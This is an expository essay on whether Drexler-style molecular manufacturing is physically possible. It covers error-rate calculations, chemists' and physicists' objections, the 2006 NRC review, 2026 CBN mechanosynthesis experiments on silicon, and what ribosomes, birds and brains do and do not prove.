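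How small the errors must be depends on how many operations a product needs. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) puts the requirement at fewer than one error in a billion operations. If each operation fails with probability p, the chance of making N placements without an error is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If an arm of 4 million atoms is built one atom at a time, a failure rate of one in a billion per placement gives a 99.6 per cent chance of a perfect copy. At one in 10,000, roughly the rate at which ribosomes make mistakes, the arm would contain about 400 errors. A 99 per cent success rate, which would be a good yield for a chemical reaction, would leave 40,000 errors.

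Already in his first paper on molecular nanotechnology, published in 1981 and reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler said that heat and radiation made some error rate inevitable. He proposed rejecting faulty components before assembly and designing machines to tolerate the remaining faults.

The calculation shows that heat does not rule out positioning molecules to within a fraction of a bond length at room temperature. It does not cover what happens once the molecule arrives, when the reaction may produce something unwanted or the tip may break or change shape. The spring model also assumes the arm's stiffness, so it does not show that anyone can build an arm that stiff.

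### Chemists' doubts in 1990

Chemists were raising objections before *Nanosystems* appeared. For *Critique of Nanotechnology*, a four-part debate with Drexler in *Whole Earth Review*, Garfinkel (1990) took some of Drexler's designs to chemists at MIT. Robert Silby complained that Drexler treated molecules as mechanical parts, whereas "molecules are not rigid" and instead vibrate and bend. Drexler replied that all objects vibrate and bend, and machines work anyway. He agreed that thermal vibrations become extremely important at this scale, and said he had calculated them for his logic rods and assembler arms.

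Garfinkel also asked how an arm would find the molecules it needed. To see them, it would need light with a wavelength as short as an atom, which means X-rays, and a nanomachine could hardly produce X-rays without breaking apart. Drexler agreed, but said the arm would not need to see. Special-purpose machinery, somewhat like enzymes, would catch molecules from the surrounding solution and load them, facing the right way, onto something like a conveyor belt. The arm would pick them up from a known position, as factory robots do. Diffusion would bring molecules to the machine but play no part in their final placement.

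Rick Danheiser raised the sharpest chemical objection, saying that some structures in the rod computer "can't possibly exist". They contained a four-membered ring resembling cyclobutadiene, which is unstable. Drexler answered that cyclobutadiene is unstable because its molecules react with each other, starting at about 25 degrees above absolute zero. The reaction requires two molecules to meet in a suitable orientation, which the computer's structure would prevent. Chemists can already keep the ring intact at room temperature by surrounding it with bulky side groups. Drexler telephoned Danheiser and reported that Danheiser agreed.

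Garfinkel still thought the method made Drexler too hard to refute. If a critic proved that one arrangement of atoms was unstable, Drexler could offer another. Drexler said his designs were intended only to show that devices with certain capabilities were physically possible, and were not predictions. Showing this takes only one working design, so he was entitled to replace a bad part. But the result is only as good as the design's least-examined part, so the replacement needs to be checked as carefully as the original.

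### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers faced two fundamental problems.

Smalley called one of his objections "fat fingers". In an ordinary reaction, five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together in a space about a nanometre across. Smalley thought that complete control would require a manipulator for each atom, and there isn't room for so many. Freitas and Merkle reply that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can be fixed to a surface while a single tip brings the other to it, as Ho and Lee had already shown with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If the space near a tip is too cramped for single atoms, ordinary chemistry could make blocks of 10 to 100 atoms for the manipulator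 to assemble.

The other problem he raised was "sticky fingers". The manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom being moved, so it would often be impossible to release that atom in the right place. The usual answer is to use a tool that binds the atom more weakly than the workpiece will. One tool in the *MIT Technology Review* article carries a hydrogen atom on tin, because the hydrogen-tin bond is especially weak. Carbon holds hydrogen more strongly by very roughly 30 kT at room temperature, so once the atom can move freely between the two, the odds against its staying on the tin are about e³⁰, or ten trillion to one. Some tools could also break the bond by force. Drexler proposed one that would insert a reactive carbon group into the workpiece, twist through 90 degrees to break part of the bond between the group and the tool, and then pull away to break the rest.

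Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters. In his introduction to the exchange, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) explains that the question was whether molecular assemblers are physically possible. Drexler wrote that his assemblers did not need "Smalley fingers" and would instead position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours.

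Smalley took this as an admission that fingers would not work, and asked what Drexler would use instead. He argued that if it was something like an enzyme, the machine would need water and could not make anything unstable in water. He noted that living things make a huge variety of materials, but no silicon crystals, steel or aluminium.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioners would bring the reactants together, instead of solvents and random motion. Chemical groups placed next to the reaction site could reproduce the helpful effects of a solvent or catalyst, and holding the molecules in position would prevent most side reactions, because the wrong molecules would never come into contact. For suitably chosen reactants, he expected a million or more steps per second, as reliable as the digital switches in a computer.

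In the last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He argued that the right reaction requires the atoms to move together in a particular way, and that a simple arm controls only a few of their many possible motions. Drexler had said that if one reaction failed, an engineer could change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions could be anything but "a very, very short list".

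This last point is much stronger than the finger arguments, but it is a smaller claim, because a short list would still permit some mechanosynthesis. A factory would need a long enough list. The *MIT Technology Review* article proposes four tools: one to remove hydrogen, one to add it, one to add pairs of carbon atoms, and one to insert single carbon atoms. It argues that these would be enough to build a wide range of stiff hydrocarbon structures, including struts, bearings, gears and arms. However, the tool that adds hydrogen contains tin, and the one that adds carbon pairs holds them by oxygen atoms, so the four tools could not make a complete new set of tools. A factory that copies itself would need a longer list or a supply of ready-made tools.

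None of the people GiveWell interviewed in 2015 suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible. One of them was the physicist Philip Moriarty, whose laboratory works with single atoms. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty says Smalley misunderstood key aspects of the proposal but raised other important criticisms. He calls Drexler's choice of materials in *Nanosystems* "careful and clever", but does not see why anyone claims the same methods would extend to nearly every element.

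Diamond was a good choice because of its surface. When hydrogen covers certain diamond surfaces, the carbon atoms keep the same pattern as in the interior and have no free bonds, so a tool can work on one site at a time. Moriarty wrote on Soft Machines that few other materials offer such a surface. In many other materials, the outer atoms shift into new patterns, which a tool would have to deal with first.

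### Jones on surfaces and Brownian motion

Richard Jones accepted from the beginning that machines on the scale of single molecules are possible, since cells are full of them. He called *Nanosystems* a carefully written book that reflected the science of its time well. He objects on physical grounds to the idea of shrinking ordinary mechanical engineering to the nanoscale. He argues that surface forces are strong at that scale and that Brownian motion, the random motion that heat causes, is everywhere. He thinks proponents seriously underestimate both.

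A rough calculation shows why surface forces matter. Two flat surfaces a distance D apart attract each other with an energy per unit area of about

A ÷ (12πD²),

where A depends on the material and is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for diamond. If the surfaces are 0.2 nanometres apart and the contact is 10 nanometres square, the energy is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or nearly 5,000 kT. Heat would never shake such parts loose, and a machine that touched them together by accident would have to pull them apart.

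The attraction does not stop parts from sliding, though. In a bearing, the contact area stays the same as the shaft turns, so the total attraction hardly changes. The only resistance comes from small energy barriers as the atoms on one surface pass those on the other. Drexler's designs give the two surfaces atomic patterns that do not line up, so most of these barriers cancel. *Nanosystems* treats this in detail and also uses surface attraction to join blocks. But low static friction does not guarantee low losses at high speed, and Rintamaki says friction in nanomachines is still poorly understood and needs more experiments. The problem Jones raises is therefore more likely to make the machines slower or less efficient than to rule them out.

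In a factory sealed in a vacuum, no outside molecules strike the parts, so the only Brownian motion is the parts' own thermal vibration, which the spring calculation covers. In the bloodstream, water and other molecules also hit a device constantly. Jones expects the most trouble with devices that must work in ordinary surroundings, rather than in a very good vacuum at very low temperatures. In *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (*IEEE Spectrum*, June 2008), he added that machines restricted to cold vacuums would have almost no economic importance. That objection does not hold if only the factory needs such conditions. A diamond part made in a vacuum can be used in air once hydrogen covers its surface.

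In the same article Jones questioned whether small diamond parts would keep their shape. In a very small, round diamond crystal, the outer one or two layers of carbon atoms spontaneously rearrange themselves into graphite. A gear tooth a few atoms wide is nearly all surface, so this could destroy it. The answer again is hydrogen, which ties up the free bonds that would otherwise pull the surface into a new shape. Adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms with the structure of diamond and hydrogen on the outside, melts at about 270 °C and recrystallises unharmed. Small size alone therefore doesn't make diamond structures unstable, but some proposed parts might still be unstable, especially while a tool is building them and some of their bonds are bare.

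Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of Jones's points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones would probably accept part of that description. He does not claim that the designs break a physical law, and his other complaints concern work not yet done. He objects that many vital components in *Nanosystems* are "black boxes", because Drexler specifies what they do but not how they work. Proponents also disagree on a route. Freitas and Merkle prefer to work directly with diamond, while Drexler prefers to start with soft, biological materials. Jones sees no clear way to get from soft machines to hard ones.

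He also doubts that the result would be worth the effort. In medicine, computing and energy, he says, the strength of diamond matters less than it does in manufacturing, and other kinds of nanotechnology may achieve the same goals sooner. An engineer should compare the proposed machines with the technology of several decades from now, and Jones does not expect them to compare favorably.

### The 2006 review

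In 2006, at the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council examined the feasibility of large-scale manufacturing with site-specific chemistry. It devoted four pages to the subject in its review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme. According to GiveWell, the committee identified no specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations, but it did not consider them a reliable basis for predicting what future factories could do.

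In a 2006 letter, Drexler quotes the review as saying that quantities such as error rates, speed and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". GiveWell quotes a blunter sentence, which says that the range of reaction cycles, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Both versions separate calculation from prediction, but Drexler's puts more emphasis on what can be calculated.

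The distinction matters because exploratory engineering is meant to give lower bounds. The committee did not accept Drexler's figures as reliable lower bounds, but it did not say they were wrong. It found his work hard to evaluate because the work fell outside both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theoretical models.

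Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But its report covered the subject in only two pages, and GiveWell thinks those were mostly about the assemblers of *Engines of Creation*. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler stressed that readers should keep that book's claims separate from those of *Nanosystems*.

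### Which objections deny that the machines are possible

Some of these objections, if correct, would mean that physics forbids molecular manufacturing. Others would mean only that nobody knows how to develop it, or that it would perform less well than Drexler calculated.

| Objection | What it would rule out | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum uncertainty | Any precise molecular machine | Wrong: the effect is tiny for a heavy arm |
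| Heat | Precise placement at room temperature | Wrong for stiff arms; right for soft ones |
| Fat and sticky fingers | All mechanosynthesis | Wrong as a general rule |
| Too few reliable reactions | A general-purpose factory | Open |
| Surface forces and friction | The highest speeds and efficiencies | Open |
| Unstable small parts | Particular designs | Has to be checked part by part |
| Black boxes and no agreed path | A known route, not the machine itself | Largely correct |
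| Better alternatives | A reason to build it | A judgment about future markets |

Freitas and Merkle note that critics have a much harder task because a proof of impossibility must cover every design, including those nobody has thought of. But proponents still have to produce one design that works, and *Nanosystems* does not specify a complete factory down to the atom. The claim that physics permits molecular manufacturing is therefore strong for single placements and simple stiff parts. For a whole factory, it depends mainly on whether there are enough reliable reactions to build every part, including the tools that carry out those reactions.

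## What has been built with molecular precision up to 2026

Laboratories have moved single atoms since 1990. Making chemical bonds at chosen places has been much harder. In 2026, a laboratory became the first to report building up carbon structures by repeating the same mechanical step.

### Moving single atoms

The main instrument for this work is the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). It holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre from a surface and applies a small voltage, so electrons cross the gap. The current falls roughly tenfold for each additional tenth of a nanometre, which makes it a very sensitive measure of distance. As the tip scans the surface, the instrument raises and lowers it to keep the current steady, and a plot of those heights gives an image of the atoms.

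In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drag xenon atoms across a nickel surface until they spelled the company's initials. The tip could pull the atoms along because only a weak attraction held them to the nickel. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so no chemical bonds formed. Later, a computer-controlled microscope at NIST, the US standards institute, arranged cobalt atoms on copper into a square, a triangle and a circle without human help, and assembled a NIST logo 40 nanometres wide.

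Covalent bonds hold atoms much more tightly. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes two ways of working with them. In one, electrons from the microscope's tip knock selected hydrogen atoms off a hydrogen-coated silicon surface. Researchers then let in a gas whose molecules stick only at the bare spots. Engineers have used this method to make transistors that work through a single embedded atom. But the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, and so far the method places only a few elements precisely, including phosphorus and arsenic.

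The other way is to use light, heat or the tip to join organic molecules that lie on a metal surface. In a related technique, chemists in 2019 used the tip to strip carbon monoxide from a larger molecule, leaving a ring of 18 carbon atoms. Structures made like this are nearly always flat, because the pieces can't leave the surface.

The tip caused much of the difficulty. Researchers seldom know exactly how the last few atoms of a metal tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something. This makes reactions hard to plan, because the tip is one of the reactants.

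### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to build with diamond from the start. They began working on this together in 2000 at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and their informal group grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration. According to the group's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries by 2010.

The Collaboration planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures under computer control, find a way to run huge numbers of these operations in parallel, and then build a nanofactory. It aimed to finish the first three steps by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories on sale by 2030. It thought it needed $1 million to $5 million a year, but its members contributed time and equipment worth about $200,000 a year up to 2007 and about $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010.

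They produced mostly calculations. In one early design, two germanium atoms at the end of a diamond-like cage held a pair of carbon atoms. An arm would press the pair onto a diamond surface and then pull the tool away. In simulations the carbon bonded to the surface easily, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy, or more than 100 kT at room temperature. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the carbon in place took about 5 electronvolts, which an arm could supply, but pulling the carbon back off the surface took less. The tool failed to leave its carbon behind in four out of five simulated runs. A version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time.

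A later, more detailed simulation raised the germanium tool's predicted success rate from 20 per cent to 100 per cent. The increase came from a change in the method of calculation, and no experiment had shown which figure was more accurate.

In 2007 the Collaboration finished calculations for nine tools and 65 reaction sequences. According to the calculations, these could make diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, and reload the tools after use. If the reactions work, they are the best answer so far to Smalley's objection that very few reactions would be reliable.

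In 2008, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham set out to test some of the Collaboration's proposals, with about $3 million from Britain's engineering research council. Moriarty had criticised the proposals in detail a few years earlier, but joined the Collaboration after corresponding with Freitas. His group needed an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on a tip instead of a current. After ten months of work on diamond, they had only a few blurred images.

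Moriarty later explained why diamond was so difficult. On silicon, an operator can restore a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it gently into the surface, which leaves silicon atoms at its end. Diamond is too hard for that, so the operator has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back, which can take a very long time. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also hard to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200 °C. The group switched to silicon and did much better, using the force of a tip to flip surface atoms between two positions. This controlled chemical bonds mechanically but added nothing to the surface.

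The Collaboration published little after the early 2010s. In 2023 a computational physicist reviewed its work with Moriarty's help and judged this line of research nearly dead. He thought the researchers had made a genuine attempt at a very hard problem, and that a new imaging technique might one day revive the research. He guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing rate of research.

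That was a fair reading of the published record, but some of the work had moved into a company. According to a scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 with two leading advocates of diamondoid nanotechnology, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, when it became CBN Nano Technologies. CBN began publishing papers in 2025, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors.

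### Turning the microscope upside down

CBN addressed the problem of the unknown tip by swapping the roles of tip and surface. In an ordinary STM, a sharp tip images a broad, flat sample. In CBN's inverted-mode STM, the moving part is broad and flat, and the sharp objects are molecules standing on the sample below.

The moving part is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C blunts the point and leaves a clean crystal terrace, tens of nanometres across, at the top. As the terrace passes over each standing molecule, that molecule acts as the tip and produces an image of the terrace. The operator can therefore change tips by moving to another molecule and still see the same atoms. The operator also uses these molecules as tools to build on the terrace.

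Each molecule has a rigid body, an adamantane cage in which a germanium atom replaces one of the carbons. Three flexible legs end in oxygen atoms that bond to the silicon. A pair of carbon atoms at the top is capped with an iodine atom, because the bare pair would react with almost anything it touched. CBN had tried the general idea in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) with a simpler molecule that had four identical arms around a germanium atom. Three arms could serve as legs while the fourth pointed upwards to present a single carbon atom with two hydrogens.

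Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they place a pair of carbon atoms:

1. They prepare the site. Hydrogen covers the silicon terrace and makes it unreactive. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove between two rows of silicon, leaving two free bonds.
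2. They move the tool away from the site and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off.
3. They line up the tool with the middle of the two free bonds and set the voltage to zero, so that no current flows.
4. They bring the two surfaces together, draw them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed they try again, going 50 picometres closer each time, about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond.
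5. At a certain distance the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms.
6. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the carbon pair and the germanium breaks. The pair stays on the terrace, tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.
7. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

The zero voltage in the third step rules out the electron-driven reactions of earlier experiments. Barrera and colleagues had tested the principle on a simpler task, removing single hydrogen atoms, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. They calculated that an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts holds the hydrogen in place when the surfaces are farther apart. At 4 K, that is about 3,500 times the thermal energy, kT, so heat would never move the atom. As the surfaces approach, the barrier disappears and the hydrogen crosses to the tool.

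### Carbon on prepared silicon

The researchers placed one carbon pair, then a second pair next to it. They then returned to each pair and added two more atoms, making two chains of four. Their results, all at 4 K, were:

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| First pair extended to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
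| Second pair extended to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four yields gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the whole sequence without a mistake. The largest pattern shown was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Each pair bonds to the silicon but not to its neighbours, so the X is not a single carbon object. The longest continuous piece of carbon was the four-atom chain. Once in place, the pairs stayed intact through days to weeks of further work.

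An STM image doesn't identify elements, so Cowie and colleagues had to infer what they had made. They have good evidence for the pairs. The images match simulations and have the right symmetry, known surface defects look different, and other experiments have produced the same structure from acetylene. The four-atom chain is new to chemistry, and one feature of its simulated image doesn't appear in the real one, which the researchers attribute to limited resolution.

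Of the 351 attempts in the table, 24 failed. In nine of these failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off a neighbouring site instead of depositing its carbon. This may have happened because the tool bends sideways on its flexible legs, the problem that led Drexler to insist on stiffness. The tool seems to have pulled out a silicon atom in only one failure.

The low yield of the last step, which repeatedly gave the same wrong product, may be more important. The researchers suspect that either the tool bonded to the neighbouring finished chain, or the new chain did so before it could settle into place. Every carbon atom in diamond has close neighbours, so such crowding could become a bigger problem as the structures grow.

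The experiment also directly tests Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. The carbon pair has to detach from the germanium and stay on the silicon. The calculated strengths of the two bonds are almost equal, at 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts, and the difference slightly favours the wrong result. The carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon anyway, so Smalley was wrong about this reaction. But a critic could also say that comparing bond strengths would not have predicted the yield, and the National Research Council's committee had made much the same complaint in 2006.

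### Bare silicon, and a tool for removing atoms

In June 2026 CBN reported using the same tool on bare silicon, with no prepared site and no hydrogen coating to protect the surrounding atoms (Blue, Morin and colleagues 2026, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*). The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. In many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three positions. At these rates the researchers could aim for a particular arrangement over only about five steps. At 54 per cent, five successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

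The difference between 54 and 93 per cent comes largely from preparing the site. On the hydrogen-coated surface, a carbon pair can attach to two free bonds and very little else. This supports Drexler's argument that positioning can prevent side reactions, though the surroundings need as much design as the tool.

Blue and colleagues then designed a tool to do the opposite job. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair about 5 per cent more strongly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 trials at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left its carbon behind. Blue and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the change of a single atom. Since the legs changed too, the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes, but it shows that chemists can choose the outcome of a reaction by redesigning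 the tool.

The researchers used this tool to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size. When one operation left a loose silicon atom on the surface, they found it in the next image and removed it with another tool. This was the first example of error correction in this work.

Each tool works only once. After it has transferred its carbon or picked up an atom, the operator uses a fresh molecule, and CBN has not yet shown how to reload a used one. The few operations demonstrated so far include removing hydrogen, removing silicon, attaching a carbon pair to silicon and attaching one carbon pair to another. None of these took place on diamond, so the Collaboration's original first step remains undone.

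As of December 2026, no laboratory outside CBN appears to have published a replication. Another group would need the custom molecules and the silicon probes. The underlying data are part of CBN's intellectual property, though academics may request them. The company has also filed patents on parts of the work. *Mechanosynthesis*, an assessment from a cryonics publication that hopes the technology will succeed, also lists independent replication as an open question. According to its account of CBN's conference abstracts, the next experiments will use carbon pairs that carry one or two hydrogen atoms. A pair with one hydrogen has two different ends, so the tool would have to control which way the pair points as well as where it goes.

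### How small errors multiply

A yield of 93 per cent is far too low for building a machine, because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a single failure ruins the object, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007,

or 0.07 per cent, about one object in 1,400. The unrounded yield of 184 in 197 gives 0.11 per cent. The answer is very sensitive to the yield. At the ends of the confidence interval, 89 and 96 per cent, it ranges from one in 115,000 to one in 59. For nine steps, the number in the X, the chance is about 52 per cent.

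An object that takes a million steps to build needs an error rate below about one in a million steps if most copies are to be perfect. At that rate, 37 per cent would be perfect, and at one in ten million, 90 per cent would be.

The silicon-removing tool never failed, but 163 trials are too few to show that it is anywhere near this standard. A tool that failed 1.8 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record over that many trials. The results therefore rule out failure rates much above 1.8 per cent, but not a rate of 1 per cent, at which only 37 per cent of 100-step objects would be perfect.

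Repair would change these figures a great deal. CBN's operators already inspect the site after every step. If they could also undo every mistake, a 100-step object would need about 108 placement attempts, plus the repairs. If one failure in ten were permanent instead, about 0.7 per cent of steps would end in a fatal error, and about half of all 100-step objects would be perfect. For a million-step object, no more than about one failure in 70,000 could be permanent.

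Some of the mistakes look repairable. When a tool removes the wrong hydrogen atom, for instance, the operator needs to put one back, and other researchers showed in 2017 that a microscope tip can bond single hydrogen atoms to silicon. A misplaced carbon chain would be harder to remove, and nobody has yet demonstrated how to do it.

### The gap with Drexler's projections

CBN's papers don't say how long each placement takes, but the procedure allows a rough estimate. In the hydrogen experiment, the operators made four approaches, each deeper than the last, and took an image after each. Preparing the site, uncapping the tool and checking the result also require images. If a placement takes eight images at about two minutes each, it takes roughly a quarter of an hour, which is a rate of about 10⁻³ placements per second. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but Drexler's figure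 of a million per second is about a billion times higher.

| Measure | Projected | Achieved by December 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placements per second, one device | 10⁶ | about 10⁻³ (estimate) | about 9 orders of magnitude |
| Errors per placement | below 10⁻⁹ | about 0.07 | nearly 8 orders of magnitude |
| Atoms placed in one product | 5 × 10²⁵ (1 kg of carbon) | 18 | more than 24 orders of magnitude |
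| Working temperature | about 300 K | 4 K for adding carbon, 77 K for removing silicon | a factor of 75, or of 4 |

The error figure in the second column is the requirement that *MIT Technology Review* published in 1997.

Other kinds of atomic assembly are slow too. Adrien (2026) reports in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* that an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one by one to make a structure with chosen electronic properties. In that time, one of Drexler's arms would perform 90 billion operations.

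The enormous gap in product size has two main causes. To place 5 × 10²⁵ atoms in 10⁴ seconds, at a million a second for each arm, a factory would need

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 10⁶) = 5 × 10¹⁵ arms.

In each of these experiments, one microscope acts as a single arm. The number of arms accounts for nearly 16 orders of magnitude of the gap in atoms placed per second, and the speed of each arm accounts for about nine. A faster microscope would close only the part due to speed. To get enough arms, engineers would need machines that can make more machines, which would require many more working reactions.

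Smaller targets are much closer in atom count. The planetary gear, with about 3,500 atoms, has roughly 200 times as many as the X, and an arm of 4 million atoms has about 200,000 times as many. But both are solid three-dimensional objects, and Moriarty pointed out in 2023 that nobody had built even a rudimentary one with a scanning probe. The X and the short chains lie along a surface, and the L-shaped pit is a hole in an existing crystal. They are steps towards building in three dimensions, but arguably don't yet count as even rudimentary solid objects.

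The gap is smallest for temperature, though it may be harder to close than it looks. In the spring model, a part's typical displacement grows with the square root of the temperature, so the same tool would move up to nine times as far out of position at room temperature (300 K) as at 4 K. If its flexible legs already cause some of the mistakes at 4 K, it would probably make more at 300 K. But the silicon-removing tool worked perfectly at 77 K, so at least one of these reactions doesn't need to be as cold as 4 K.

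These experiments test only part of what Drexler proposed. The tool is a molecule, but a laboratory microscope in a vacuum chamber moves it. CBN has therefore shown that some of the chemistry at the tip works, but not whether molecular motors, bearings or conveyors would work.

### Proteins and DNA

Drexler's first proposal, in 1981, was to begin with designed proteins. This route is now far ahead of CBN's in product size and number of copies. Ventura (2026) notes in *Engines of Creation at 40* that researchers can now fold DNA into programmed shapes and use AI to design proteins. In DNA origami, the usual folding method, about 200 short strands pull one long strand into shape. The result has several hundred thousand atoms, and a test tube can hold billions of copies because the pieces find their places through random motion. Researchers have made boxes, spheres and flasks this way, and one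 team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. Chemists have also built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and sets it down elsewhere when they change the acidity of the solution. But the structures are floppy and often contain defects, and the Nanofactory Collaboration argues that factories made from such materials could never produce anything close to diamond in strength or stiffness. Drexler expects soft machines to help build harder ones, in stages, but nobody has yet used a DNA or protein machine to make a stiff covalent part of the kind in *Nanosystems*.

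## What ribosomes, birds and brains prove about artificial machines

Every living cell contains machines that build with molecular precision. Drexler cites them as evidence that artificial molecular machines are possible, and people who expect intelligent machines cite the brain in much the same way. Both arguments start from existence proofs, which are easy to overinterpret.

If something exists, physical law permits at least its level of capability, in the material it is made of and under the conditions in which it works. Its existence doesn't prove that anything could be more capable, that another material would do as well, or that it would work under other conditions. It also doesn't prove that engineers could make a copy, because they may have no way to repeat the steps by which it evolved.

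In the comments on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that small animals such as fruit flies already show that an industry could double in size every one to three days, using air, power and simple feed. AI systems would direct the animals by remote control. Another reader replied that either millions of flies would have to merge into larger machines without overheating, or each fly would need abilities that no fly has ever had. Flies show that fast copying is possible, but not that it can be combined with industrial work.

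### What each example shows

A ribosome reads a strand of messenger RNA three letters at a time and adds the matching amino acid to a growing chain. A different message gives a different protein. Ribosomes therefore prove that programmable assembly from about twenty standard parts is possible in water at ordinary temperatures. Ribosomes also make enzymes, which help to produce materials other than protein, such as bone and wood. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that algae are solar-powered factories, microns wide, that can double in number in less than a day.

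The proof covers only the accuracy and speed that ribosomes actually have. A biologist commenting on *For FAI*, another LessWrong post, says that about 10 per cent of the large proteins in the body have an amino acid out of place. This fits the usual error rate of about one in 10,000, since a protein of 1,000 amino acids then has a chance of at least one error of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

Drexler's factories would need an error rate about 100,000 times lower. They would also need arms that make a million placements a second, while a bacterial ribosome adds roughly 20 amino acids a second.

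Birds and brains have similar restrictions:

| Natural example | What it shows is possible | What the argument adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | Programmable assembly of proteins in water | Stiff materials, a vacuum, much greater speed and accuracy |
| Bird | Flight by a heavier-than-air animal, using muscle | Metal, engines, greater speed and load |
| Brain | General problem-solving in living tissue, on about 20 watts | Electronic hardware, better-than-human thought |

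Engineers have since supplied what was missing in the case of birds, by building aircraft. The other two cases still need an argument.

Changing the material is easier to justify for brains than for ribosomes. A simulated ribosome makes no protein, because protein is a physical substance. But the solution to a problem is information, which a simulated brain could produce as well as a real one. Chalmers's argument from simulation therefore works for thought but not for manufacturing. It supports only human-level ability, perhaps at higher speed, so claims of greater ability need another argument.

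### Why organisms fall short of physical limits

The usual argument is that natural selection is a poor designer because it works through mutations that mostly have to be useful one at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an adaptation that requires five genes, each carried by one-tenth of a population. Only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, so the combination has almost no chance to spread, however useful it is.

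For the same reason, natural selection can't go back and redesign. The giraffe's laryngeal nerve takes a fifteen-foot detour because it began in fish as a straight connection between brain and gills, then lengthened along with the neck. Its signals now take ten to twenty times longer than they would by a direct route. In vertebrate eyes, the nerves lie in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a hole at the back, which creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have the nerves behind and no blind spot. They show that living tissue permits a better layout, at least in this respect.

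Selection is also slow. If a mutation increases reproductive success by a fraction s in a population of N, the time it takes to spread to everyone is roughly

t ≈ (2 ln N) ÷ s generations.

For an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, this gives 768 generations, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares use. For a population of a million it gives 921, but they give 2,763, which is correct only for a 1 per cent advantage. Even a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading, because bad luck usually eliminates it while it is still rare.

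This part of the argument applies well to the human brain, which evolved recently. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over the past two to three million years, or about 100,000 generations. If each such mutation takes 921 generations to spread, about a hundred could have spread one after another in that time, although many can spread at once. It would be surprising if so short a process had produced the best possible design.

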